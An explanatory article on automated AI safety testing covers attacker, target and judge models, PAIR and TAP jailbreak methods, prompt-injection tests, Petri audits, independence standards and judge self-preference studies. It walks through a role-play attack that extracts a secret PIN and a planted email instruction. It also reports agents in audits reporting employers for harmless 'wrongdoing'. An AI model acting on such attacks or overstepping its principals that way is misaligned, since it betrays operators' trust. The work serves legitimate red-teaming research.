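# Using a separate attacker model in AI safety testing: independence, coverage, reproducibility and cost

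## The attacker, the target and the judge in an automated safety test

In an automated safety test, AI models do much of the work that human testers used to do in testing another AI model. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to refuse certain requests, guard confidential information and behave honestly. Testers then look for inputs that make this training fail, a practice called red teaming after the military exercise in which one side plays the enemy. Writing thousands of these inputs and reading the replies by hand is slow, so since about 2022 researchers have increasingly used models for both tasks.

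An automated safety test has three roles. The target is the model under test. The attacker is the model that writes the prompts or scenarios meant to make the target fail. The judge, which may be a model or an ordinary program, decides whether the target failed. One model can fill two or all three of these roles.

### One goal, three rounds

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential version of the test loop called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and the judge scores the prompt and reply. If the score is too low to count as a success, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and score and writes a new prompt. The loop ends at the first success or when the permitted attempts run out.

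Suppose the target is a help-desk assistant. Its system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every conversation, contains the PIN 7316 and an order to keep it secret. The tester sets the goal of getting the target to state the PIN. In the first round, the attacker asks for it outright. The target declines, and the judge scores the attempt 1 on a scale from 1 to 10. The attacker notes in a sentence or two why the attempt failed, then poses as a technician who has to confirm the number. The target declines again but reveals that the PIN begins with a 7, and the judge scores the attempt 4. In the third round, the attacker supplies the 7 and asks the target to complete a maintenance form. The target fills in 7316, the judge scores the attempt 10, and the loop stops.

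The attacker's short note on each failure helps it succeed. When Chao and colleagues removed the note, the success rate against one target fell from 93% to 87%. The attacker keeps the whole history, but in PAIR the target receives each prompt in a new conversation and has no record of earlier rounds. Multi-turn methods instead continue a single conversation with the target.

For a PIN, the judge could be a few lines of code that search the reply for the four digits. This code costs little to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it would score round two simply as a failure and would miss a PIN spelled out in words. Dangerous advice has no fixed string to search for, so testers usually use a model as the judge.

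### The attack success rate

The PIN test contributes one entry to the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test goals on which at least one attack within a stated number of attempts succeeds:

ASR at N attempts = goals with at least one success in N attempts ÷ all goals

The ASR depends on how many attempts the attacker is allowed, so that number is part of the result. The PIN goal, for example, counts against the target only if the attacker gets at least three attempts. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the ASR would be 5% with one attempt and about 72% with 25. Real attempts are not independent, since the attacker learns from its failures and also repeats itself, but more attempts still raise the ASR. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) allows up to 25 attempts per goal. Chao and colleagues run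 30 separate streams of three rounds each, or at most 90 queries, because they found that most successes came in the first or second round.

The judge's errors directly affect the measured failure rate. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 prompts and replies, about half of them real failures, and compared six candidate judges with the experts' majority vote. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with that vote most often, at 88%. It flagged 16% of the harmless replies and missed 7% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, flagged only 7% of the harmless replies but missed 47% of the harmful ones. If exactly half of a batch of replies were failures, the measured failure rate would be about 55% with GPT-4 as the judge and 30% with Llama Guard. Chao and colleagues nevertheless chose Llama Guard, because they preferred undercounting to false alarms and because other researchers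 can download it and repeat the experiment.

A judge guides the attacker from round to round and produces the final verdict. Panfilov and colleagues separate these two jobs. In their study, the attacker model also grades the replies during the attack, and a neutral judge that took no part in the attack scores every reply afterwards. They found that the choice of judge during the attack made no difference to the attack success rate (ASR) once the number of attempts was high. Separating the jobs helps when comparing attackers, because a change in the ASR cannot then come from a change in the final scoring.

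### Harmful answers, planted instructions and open-ended audits

In the best-known tests, the attacker plays the user, and its goal is to get a specific piece of harmful content that the target should refuse to produce. A success is called a jailbreak. There are standard lists of these goals. The one Chao and colleagues use has 100 entries in ten categories, including physical harm and disinformation.

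Tests for prompt injection, or injected instructions, apply to targets that read outside material while working for a user. The attacker writes text that the tester plants in an email, a web page or the output of a software tool, and it never speaks to the target as its user. In the PIN case, an honest user might ask the assistant to summarise the morning's messages, one of which contains a hidden instruction to send the PIN to an outside address. The judge checks what the target did, often with a simple program that looks for the forbidden action, and the result can again count towards an ASR. An attacker that is good at persuading in conversation may not be good at this, because it has only one passage of text and cannot respond to what the target says.

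In an open-ended audit, which has no single forbidden output, the attacker is called an auditor. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a widely used tool for such audits, Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions). A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation or behaviour to explore. The auditor uses it to invent a user, a workplace and simulated software tools, then converses with the target, and can rewind the conversation to take another path. A judge then reads the whole transcript. Meridian Labs and the red team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, now run the project together. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version includes more than 170 seeds, limits conversations to 30 turns by default, and has the judge score each transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as unprompted flattery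 of the user.

Averages over such marks are not an ASR, and the two kinds of test can disagree about the same reply. A help-desk assistant that has a secret PIN but answers "I have no PIN" passes the first test because it kept the secret, but an audit may mark it down for deception. Audits can also find behaviour that no one had written down as a goal. In Anthropic's trials, some targets acting as agents inside fictional companies tried to report their employer for "wrongdoing" that the scenario explicitly made harmless, such as pouring clean water into the sea. However, an open-ended audit is limited by what the auditor thinks to try. Anthropic ran its pilot on 14 models with 111 seeds, called the results very provisional, and acknowledged that using current AI systems as auditors fundamentally limits what the tests can find.

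### How the small separate attacker came about

The early work used the same model as attacker and target. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a DeepMind chatbot built from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and a hand-written prompt that made it behave as an assistant. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt. The judge was a Gopher model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained further to recognise offensive language.

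In its simplest form, this test had no feedback loop. The attacker received a one-line prompt and produced half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker on its own successes, partly with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for outputs that score well. In the most aggressive setting, the chatbot gave an offensive reply more than 40% of the time. But 78% of the questions in that setting contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept producing variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The success rate rose about tenfold while the questions became less varied, and a test needs variety for coverage, the share of a target's real failures that it finds.

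Perez and colleagues thought developers had an advantage over outsiders because they could use the target as its own attacker. They expected a model to be able to find many of its own problems. Their example was a question about the email address of a specific organisation or person, which the target had memorised. An attacker trained on different data would have been less likely to generate that question. They also warned that biases learned from training data limit both the attacker and the judge, which narrows the range of test cases. They did not compare Gopher with an attacker from another developer, so their results do not show which effect is larger. They did report that smaller versions of Gopher also worked as attackers.

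A year later, PAIR used different models as the attacker and the target. In the revised version of July 2024, Chao and colleagues mainly used Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) from the French company Mistral AI, as the attacker. For an additional set of tests they used Vicuna-13B, a smaller open-weight chat model. The targets included better-known models such as GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and two versions of Claude.

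They also compared three attackers against one target, Vicuna-13B:

| Attacker | ASR | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 78% | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 28.6 |

GPT-3.5 performed worst of the three attacker models, although it was the largest by Chao and colleagues' count. They suggest two causes. First, Mixtral and Vicuna lack the safety training of GPT-3.5, and safety training teaches a model to refuse requests like writing the manipulative prompts an attacker needs. Second, testers have more control over the output format of an open-weight model, so they lose fewer attempts to bad formatting. Both are hypotheses, since no experiment in the study isolates either one.

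Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, followed PAIR's defaults in using Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. They wanted an attacker that could follow long, complicated conversation histories and would not refuse to write prompts for harmful goals. Their method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), changes the search procedure. At each step the attacker writes four variants of a prompt, the judge discards those that have drifted from the goal, and the rest go to the target. TAP then keeps the ten best-scoring attempts for the next step. This achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 84% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 48% when the same attacker wrote only one variant per step. An ASR therefore depends on the search procedure, the judge and the number of attempts as well as the attacker and target, and a low ASR can result from a poor search, a weak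 attacker or a robust target.

Looking back at this period, Panfilov and colleagues also say that researchers habitually chose Vicuna and Mixtral because models with thorough safety training usually refuse to take part in red teaming. The small attacker from another developer thus became standard because it complied, was easy to control and was readily available, not because it was independent of the target.

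### Degrees of separation

A same-weights attacker is a copy of the target, perhaps with a different prompt. Examples are Gopher attacking the Gopher chatbot and Vicuna attacking Vicuna in both PAIR and TAP. A same-family attacker comes from the target's developer and shares its base model, training data or training methods, as small and large models in one product line usually do. A model from another developer is more distant, but it can still be related to the target. An academic group made Vicuna, for example, by further training Meta's Llama, and Llama 2 was one of the targets in both PAIR and TAP.

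A trained specialist attacker is a model trained further to attack other models. How similar it is to the target depends on the model it started from. Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that began as a copy of the target's weights. A specialist built on another company's open-weight model would start out much less similar to the target.

The attacker's price, capability and operator are separate questions from how closely it is related to the target. A copy of the target has the same price and generally the same capability, but any other attacker can be cheaper or more expensive, weaker or stronger. An example command in Meridian Labs' documentation for Petri sets a Claude model as the auditor, OpenAI's small GPT-5 mini as the target and a second Claude model as the judge. The auditor therefore has a different developer from the target but is related to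 the judge. The operator, the organisation that runs the test, is another possible connection. The UK AI Security Institute was independent of Anthropic when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it used evaluations that it had built with a pre-release version of Petri, which was then Anthropic's own tool.

Because these properties vary separately, a comparison of two attackers seldom isolates one of them. In PAIR's three-way test, the attacker with the same weights as the target finished in the middle, ten points behind Mixtral and nine ahead of GPT-3.5. The three attackers also differed in size, safety training and how far the testers could control their output. Any of these differences might have hidden an effect of sharing weights with the target or produced the appearance of one, so the ranking doesn't show whether sharing weights matters. A tester who replaces a copy of the target with a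 small model from another company changes the attacker's origin, ability and price at once. Each change may affect which failures the test finds, how much others can trust its result, and how much it costs.

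## What independence and conflict of interest mean when the tester is a model

The usual reason for using another company's model as the attacker, instead of a copy of the target, is the rule that people should not mark their own work. They may want it to pass, and they may overlook a mistake for the same reason they made it. Medical ethics has a definition of conflict of interest that covers the first problem, and software engineering has a scheme for independent testing that covers both. These were written with people and organisations in mind, so neither fits a model without some adjustment.

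### Conflict of interest

In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary interest. The committee drew on the work of the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, including *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993).

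The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as a patient's welfare or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they do harm only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. In a safety test, the primary interest is to find the target's real failures and report them accurately. One secondary interest is the developer's wish to release the model on time with good results.

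On this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it influences anyone, and a person can be influenced without knowing it. The committee decided against examining motives case by case because outsiders can rarely establish them, and trying to would be slow and intrusive. It also rejected the reply "judge my results, not my finances". Many people who rely on a result cannot assess it, and experts may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The rules are also meant to maintain public confidence, and people may not accept even a correct result from someone with a stake in it.

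Conflicts also vary in severity. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, when the relationship is long and close, and when the person has wide discretion. Automated tests also differ in discretion: the auditor and judge in an open-ended audit have far more than a program that searches a reply for a PIN, which has none. So the same tie between tester and target is more worrying in an open-ended audit than in a test with a fixed goal and a program as the judge.

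Scholars still dispute the definition of a conflict of interest. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, argues that the term already had a clear, agreed meaning in law and public policy. Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, argues that it still lacks a clear definition and proposes one based on threats to good judgement, understood as broadly as possible. This breadth matters for AI models because something can threaten a tester's judgement without being anything the tester wants.

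### Technical, managerial and financial independence

In software engineering, verification and validation means checking that a program matches its specification and does what its users need. Standard 1012 from IEEE (2005), a professional association of engineers, defines independence for this work in three parts.

Technical independence requires testers who took no part in developing the software and who form their own understanding of the problem. They should also use their own tools. They may share a tool with the developer if a separate version would cost too much, but must then check that the tool has no errors that could hide errors in the software.

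Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the testing, chooses what to test, how and when, and reports its findings without needing the developer's approval. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the testing budget, so it cannot stop an unwelcome test by cutting the funding.

An organisation can have one of these kinds of independence without the others. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a 1993 review of the Space Shuttle's software, describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme. This gave the office managerial independence, but part of its money came from the programme, so it was not financially independent. The US Navy went further with its Trident submarines by having one naval laboratory write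 the software and a separate one check it.

IEEE grades five common arrangements. In the "classical" form, a separate organisation does the testing and has all three kinds of independence in full. In the "internal" form, the developer tests with its own staff, preferably not the people who wrote the software, and each kind of independence is only conditional. Internal testers know the system well, which can outweigh the loss of objectivity. The US Air Force told the National Academies' software committee that findings took longer to reach developers when the testers were further removed from the daily work.

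The current edition of the standard is IEEE (2025), and NASA lists the same three kinds of independence in its software guidance. Participants in an AI risk workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested independent verification and validation as a possible pattern for AI, and added that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. Current practice often falls short of this, since developers mostly control the terms of outside evaluations, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) asks, as a minimum, that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on the outcome.

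An attacker model is hard to classify under IEEE's scheme. The testers configure and run it like any other tool, but it also works out what might go wrong with the target, which IEEE expects independent people to do. An institute whose staff have never worked for the developer can still use a copy of the target for most of this analysis. Technical independence therefore has to be assessed separately for the people and the model.

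An attacker that runs as a separate program or in a fresh conversation can still be the same model as the one it tests. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of models that review each other's work, therefore distinguishes structural, context and model independence. It observes that multi-agent AI systems typically give agents separate roles and contexts but run them all on one model.

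### Shared error and partiality

Shared error occurs when the attacker misses a failure because it has the same gap as the target. Suppose the help-desk assistant with the secret PIN has learned to protect the digits but doesn't recognize the PIN when it is written out in words. A copy of the assistant may have the same gap. As the attacker, it may never prompt the target for the PIN in words, and as the judge, it may pass a reply that contains the PIN in that form. This can happen even when the copy is searching for failures as hard as it can.

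*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, warns that when a system writes its own tests, the tests can share its assumptions and errors. If they do, good results on them are weak evidence that the system works.

Partiality is different, because it involves a motive. A partial tester could find the failure but doesn't look as hard, or finds it and understates its severity. The people running the test may have the motive, for example if a developer's staff choose easy scenarios before a launch. People disagree about whether a model could have one.

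A tester can measure leniency, the tendency to probe or score some models less severely than others, but partiality is only one possible cause of it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) shows how hard the causes are to separate. The study had models check answers to questions about medical images and tested whether each model accepted its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. It hid from each checker which model had written an answer, and it adjusted for some models' errors being more convincing in general. Even so, the paper acknowledges that shared blind spots or a familiar style of answer could explain a preference for a model's own errors.

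Familiarity with a text could plausibly make a judge lenient without any motive. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites research in which models' apparent preference for their own text persisted when a different model did the scoring. If judges favour familiar kinds of text, a judge from another developer may do the same.

Partiality and shared blind spots need different remedies. A tester can reduce partiality by hiding the target's identity, fixing the number of attempts in advance, using a program as the judge or having an outside organisation run the test. None of these measures helps a copy of the target find attacks it would otherwise miss. That requires an attacker with different blind spots, or people who can suggest the missing attacks.

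### The argument for a separate attacker

The case for using a different model has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The attacker decides which failures a test can find.
2. A copy or relative of the target may share its blind spots or favour it.
3. A different model does so less.
4. Therefore, testers should use a different model.

A test cannot find a failure that no attack provokes. Which attacks occur depends on what the testers tell the attacker model to look for, as well as on the model itself. *Distill to Detect* (2026) tested models secretly trained to have odd preferences. It predicted that Petri's standard instructions and scoring would under-report these preferences because they target misaligned behaviour. It therefore used new instructions and a new scoring procedure with the same auditing agent.

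Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured a similar effect in models that review code. Adding a one-sentence instruction to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of defective programs that the same model flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. Dong calls this comparison exploratory, and the instruction may also have increased false alarms.

The length of the conversation can matter as well. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare several ways of filtering a model's training data. The model trained on data from the study's own filter scored slightly better than the one trained on unfiltered data when conversations had up to 30 turns, but slightly worse when they had 10. These gaps were at most 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so neither ranking deserves much weight. Still, the instructions and the length of the test can change the results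 even if the attacker stays the same, and the premise is too strong. Rewriting the attacker's instructions may also be cheaper than replacing it.

#### Can a model have an interest?

A more basic objection to the premise that a related model may favour the target is that a model has no salary, shares or career to protect. If it has no interests, it cannot have a conflict of interest, and the only remaining worry is that the two models share blind spots.

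One reply is that the interest belongs to the attacker's developer. A company that trains both the attacker and the target wants the target to do well, and its training choices could make the attacks weaker, even unintentionally. The attacker's behaviour would then reflect the company's interest, without the attacker having one of its own. Schwab's broad definition allows another reply. If training has left a model with a tendency to attack related models less forcefully, that tendency threatens good judgement, whatever we call its cause.

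Some designers assume that a model is partial to its own vendor's work without trying to establish whether it is. Dong's code-review system, CrossAudit, will not run if its settings name the same vendor for the model that wrote the code and the model that audits it. Dong assumes that a model reviewing its own vendor's work is an "interested reader".

Dong's own comparison does not clearly support this assumption. It included a stronger auditor from the same vendor as the model that wrote the code. This auditor blocked fewer defective programs than the usual outside auditor, which could suggest favouritism, but it also blocked fewer correct ones. When Dong counted all objections, not just those serious enough to block a program, it caught more of the defects than the outside auditor. It therefore seems to have detected many faults but rated them too minor to block a program. The two auditors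 also ran with different sampling settings, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Other evidence gives reason not to presume partiality. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), a study of models acting in simulated crimes, judges did not stand out as generous to models from their own provider. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements of self-preference did not separate favouritism from real differences in quality.

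The Institute of Medicine's committee ignored motives because it thought investigating each doctor's decisions would be impractical and intrusive. That reason is weaker when the tester is a model. Researchers can run the same attacker thousands of times, change the target's name and compare the results without invading anyone's privacy. This lets them measure leniency, whereas medical policy has to presume a risk. The test doesn't reveal a motive, however, and the attacker might recognise a related model by its style even when the name is changed. The argument from public confidence still holds, because outsiders may distrust a result if the same company made the attacker and the target.

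#### How different are different models?

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, copy each other's methods and sometimes train one model on another's outputs, so using an attacker from a different developer is weak evidence that it has different blind spots. *When Does a Second Model Help?* cites an analysis of more than 350 models, largely on multiple-choice tests. On one set of results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, random choices among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the best attackers from different companies may be less independent of each other than weaker ones. However, giving the same wrong answers on these tests does not show that two attackers would overlook the same safety failure.

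*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for behaviour that results from one company's own policies by comparing the target with models from other providers. It recommends comparison models that come from different development pipelines and vary in architecture and training. A tester can use the same criteria to choose an attacker. They suggest that another company's model will help most with failures caused by the target developer's own choices, such as its rules about what to refuse, and probably less with gaps that come from text that every developer trained on.

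#### From "different" to "better"

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also assumes that the different model is otherwise as good at the job. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) had one model check another's judgements for several kinds of bias. Checkers from other families did better than a larger model from the same family on three of these biases. On sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.640 as the checker, slightly below the 0.655 that the first model achieved with no check. A checker from another family can therefore be independent and still be bad at a particular task.

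Barring models from judging their own work can also make results slightly less accurate. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used a panel of models to detect solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by an invalid shortcut. The panel agreed with human experts 77.7% of the time when models could judge their own solutions, and 75.4% when they could not. The difference is small and comes from 300 solutions. Ren and colleagues used the stricter version despite the lower agreement.

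The argument therefore favors the attacker less related to the target only when the two attackers are about equally capable and cost about the same. If they differ in ability, a tester has to weigh the failures that a related attacker would overlook against those that a weaker, unrelated one would never provoke. A tester who can afford both can use both, since the argument gives no reason to discard what a copy of the target finds.

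### Five cases

The table applies IEEE's three kinds of independence to five possible tests. The attacker model's origin alone does little to determine how independent a test is, because the technical column rates only the attacker model and the other columns rate the organisation around it.

| Case | Technical independence of the attacker | Managerial independence | Financial independence | Fault most likely to remain |
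|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the target, run by an outside institute | None | High | High, if the institute controls its own budget | Shared error |
| A rival's model, run by the target's developer | Moderate to high, depending on how the two models' training differs | Low | Low | Partiality of the developer |
| The target's helpful-only version, run by the developer | Low | Low | Low | Shared error and partiality |
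| A small attacker trained on the target's outputs | Low to moderate | Depends on who runs the test | Depends on who controls the budget | Shared error |
| One model as both attacker and judge | Depends on its relation to the target | Depends on who runs the test | Depends on who controls the budget | Error shared by attacker and judge |

An outside institute that attacks a model with a copy of itself can choose its own goals and publish what it finds. Its staff have no reason to protect the target, but the attacker has all of the target's gaps. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) similarly uses Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, as one of its two auditors and one of its two targets. As a safeguard suggested by IEEE's rule on shared tools, the institute can first test the copy on a system with known failures of the relevant kind. If the copy misses them, finding no failures in the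 real target is only weak evidence that it has none.

When a developer uses a rival's model as the attacker, the attacker may have different gaps from the target, and the rival company has no wish to make the target look good. But the developer still chooses which rival's model to use, what instructions it gets, when to stop and which results to publish. In IEEE's terms, this is internal testing with an outside tool. It may find more failures than testing with a copy of the target, but it gives outsiders little more reason to trust a favourable report.

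A helpful-only version has had no refusal training, so it will write attacks that the released target might refuse to write. In most other respects it can be nearly the same model. IEEE's advice on reused software warns of a similar problem, which it calls "inheritance of errors": engineers can easily check a program by comparing it with an earlier system, but faults hidden in the earlier system may then go unnoticed in the new one. For a helpful-only attacker, the risk depends on where a failure comes from, because the attacker probably shares gaps that come from the common base model but need not share those that refusal training introduced. The ratings for managerial and financial independence would rise if the developer gave an outside institute access to this version and the institute paid for the test.

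A small attacker model trained on the target's outputs is only partly independent of the target, even if it has a different design and owner. IEEE describes checking software against a separately built prototype. Similar errors in both could hide a fault, but IEEE considers this unlikely when the two come from independent sources. Training the attacker on the target's outputs undermines that assumption, because the attacker learns from the behaviour it is supposed to test. Some independence remains, because outputs convey only part of what a model has learned and the small model makes errors of its own. An outsider who trains and runs such an attacker is managerially independent of the developer, but the attacker still has the gaps it inherited from the target.

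IEEE's scheme doesn't cover the problem of one model acting as both attacker and judge, because both jobs fall to the testing side. This arrangement is common. *Distill to Detect* uses Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles, and *Alignment Forecasting* uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in both to test versions of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. If the model doesn't recognise some behaviour as a failure, it is unlikely to provoke that behaviour on purpose and may also pass it when it appears by accident. The model could also score its own attacks too generously, which would make the target look worse than it is.

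How much the tester's errors matter depends on the purpose of the test. *Alignment Forecasting* runs the same scenarios on each version of GPT-4.1 and reports the difference from the original model. A judge that scores every transcript half a point too high leaves those differences unchanged. But if GPT-5.5 never provokes a certain failure, or never recognises it, the comparison misses it in every version. A second judge could rescore the transcripts and catch failures that the first one missed, but eliciting failures that GPT-5.5 never provoked would require a different attacker or new instructions.

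## Whether models go easy on themselves or their relatives

Researchers have tested judges for partiality far more often than attackers. Judges are easier to study because they can all score the same fixed set of replies, while an attacker writes new text in every conversation and its success depends on its skill as well as its effort. Results for judges don't necessarily carry over to attackers. A judge that prefers familiar text may score a related model too generously, but an attacker that is familiar with a related model's habits may be better at making it fail.

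### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own outputs over equally good outputs from other models, and family preference when it favours outputs from models in its own family.

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues had models compare summaries of news articles. They reported that models could recognise their own summaries and preferred them, and that the two tendencies were correlated. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Liu and colleagues called similar behaviour "narcissistic evaluation".

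The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer over a rival's, but this overstates bias when the judge's answers are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead compares the scores a judge gives its own responses with "gold judgments", which stand in for the responses' true quality. The gold judgments can come from a majority vote of three models unrelated to the ones being compared. If the judge prefers its own answers in 80 of 100 comparisons and the panel prefers them in 70, the measured bias is ten percentage points.

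*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* shows that comparing a model's choices with a gold standard still overstates its self-preference. A model that got a question wrong often can't tell which of two answers to it is better. If it picks at random, it chooses its own worse answer about half the time, and the comparison counts all of those choices as self-preference.

The paper's solution is to replace the judge's inferior answer with another model's answer that also lost to the same rival. The judge then votes again:

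self-preference = probability of choosing its own inferior answer − probability of choosing another model's inferior answer

The judge's confusion about the question affects both probabilities, so it largely cancels out. The correction makes a large difference for judges of different sizes from the Qwen 2.5 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. These are the results on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended user requests:

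| Parameters of the judge | Average probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Self-preference after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judge looked the most biased before the correction, but it performed no better than chance. The largest judge chose its own inferior answers least often, yet it was clearly more likely to choose them than another model's inferior answers. Part of that remaining gap may come from differences in quality, because the substitute answer only has to lose to the same rival, and a strong model's losing answers may be better than the substitutes.

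The paper applied its test to four earlier studies, covering nine datasets and 16 models. About half of the earlier results remained statistically significant, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. The size of the remaining bias is less clear, because the paper describes one of its main figures, 89.6%, in two incompatible ways. In the abstract, it is the share of self-preference found in the results that survive the test, but in the introduction it is the share explained by the judges' uncertainty.

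### Judges and related models

A tester who avoids using the target as its own judge may still choose a related model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured whether judges favour answers from their own model family, using four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families. They saw each pair in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts in total, and no judge scored its own answers.

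The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, counting a tie as half a win, and gave the other families an average of 46.0%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%. Qwen therefore looks heavily biased and Yi looks impartial. But the other judges also liked Qwen's answers and disliked Yi's. Comparing judges on the same family's answers gives a different picture:

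| Family whose answers were judged | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points (before rounding) |

Awuni and colleagues explain this by splitting a judge's support for a family into four parts: an overall average, the judge's general generosity, the family's general quality (b) and an effect specific to that pairing of judge and family (γ). Comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gives 4/3 × (b + γ), which mixes quality with preference. Comparing different judges on the same family gives 4/3 × γ, because quality cancels out. The factor of 4/3 arises because the effects across the four families sum to zero, so the other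 three average −1/3 of the one being measured.

The average family preference was 6.7 points, and it barely changed when Awuni and colleagues controlled for the answers' quality, length and style. It also persisted when they used human ratings to measure quality, but this check is rough because the two raters agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

Judges assigned about twice the probability per token (piece of text) to answers from their own family as to answers from other families. Including this measure of familiarity in the analysis reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, but the result fits the idea that a judge can be lenient toward its relatives without any motive to protect them.

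A preference of this size could change a close ranking. In a snapshot of the AlpacaEval leaderboard, the median gap between adjacent entries in the top ten was 1.09 points. The order of the answers was a bigger problem, since swapping them reversed 55.4% of verdicts. Replacing a related judge therefore leaves the larger error in place if each pair is still shown in only one order.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no general self-preference among ten judges that rated selections made by themselves and other models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 favored its own selections by the largest margin, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The rest of the apparent effect came from two judges that gave inflated ratings and distinguished poorly between selections. Without them, the only remaining difference was that judges rated their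 own selections as less original. The effect also varied widely between judges, so an average near zero doesn't show that any particular judge is impartial.

Awuni and colleagues had judges choose between relatives' answers and unrelated ones, while the ten judges in the other study rated their own selections. Together, the studies suggest that partiality depends on the judge and the task, and that testers should measure it for the judge they plan to use. Neither study asked judges whether a reply was harmful, so a 6.7-point preference between two ordinary answers doesn't mean that a related judge would lower the attack success rate (ASR) by 6.7 points. A judge might prefer an answer's familiar wording and still recognise that the answer contains a secret PIN.

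### Attacks on the same model and on other models

A lenient attacker would do worse against itself or a relative than its general strength and the target's general weakness would predict. Measuring this requires several attackers, each tested against several targets. The expected result for any pair is then:

expected score = attacker's average + target's average − overall average

A score below this could indicate leniency, although shared blind spots would also lower the score. A score above it suggests that similarity to the target helps the attacker.

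Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming*, asked directly whether models attack their own type more effectively than others. The team, from IBM, used four models as both attackers and targets, with 100 goals and conversations of five turns. GPT-3.5 scored the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the highest score in each conversation, averaged over the goals:

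| Attacker | Target: Llama 2 13B | Target: Llama 2 70B | Target: GPT-3.5 | Target: Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.92 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.35 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 2.64 |

Llama 2 70B averaged 1.51 as an attacker and 1.39 as a target, and the overall average was 1.55. Adding the first two figures and subtracting the third gives an expected score of 1.35 against itself, but it scored 1.46. The other three models also did better against themselves than expected, with Llama 2 13B scoring 1.26 rather than 1.10, GPT-3.5 1.59 rather than 1.47, and Mixtral 2.64 rather than 2.30. The two Llama models also did slightly better than expected against each other. These results show no sign that the models went easy on themselves or their relatives.

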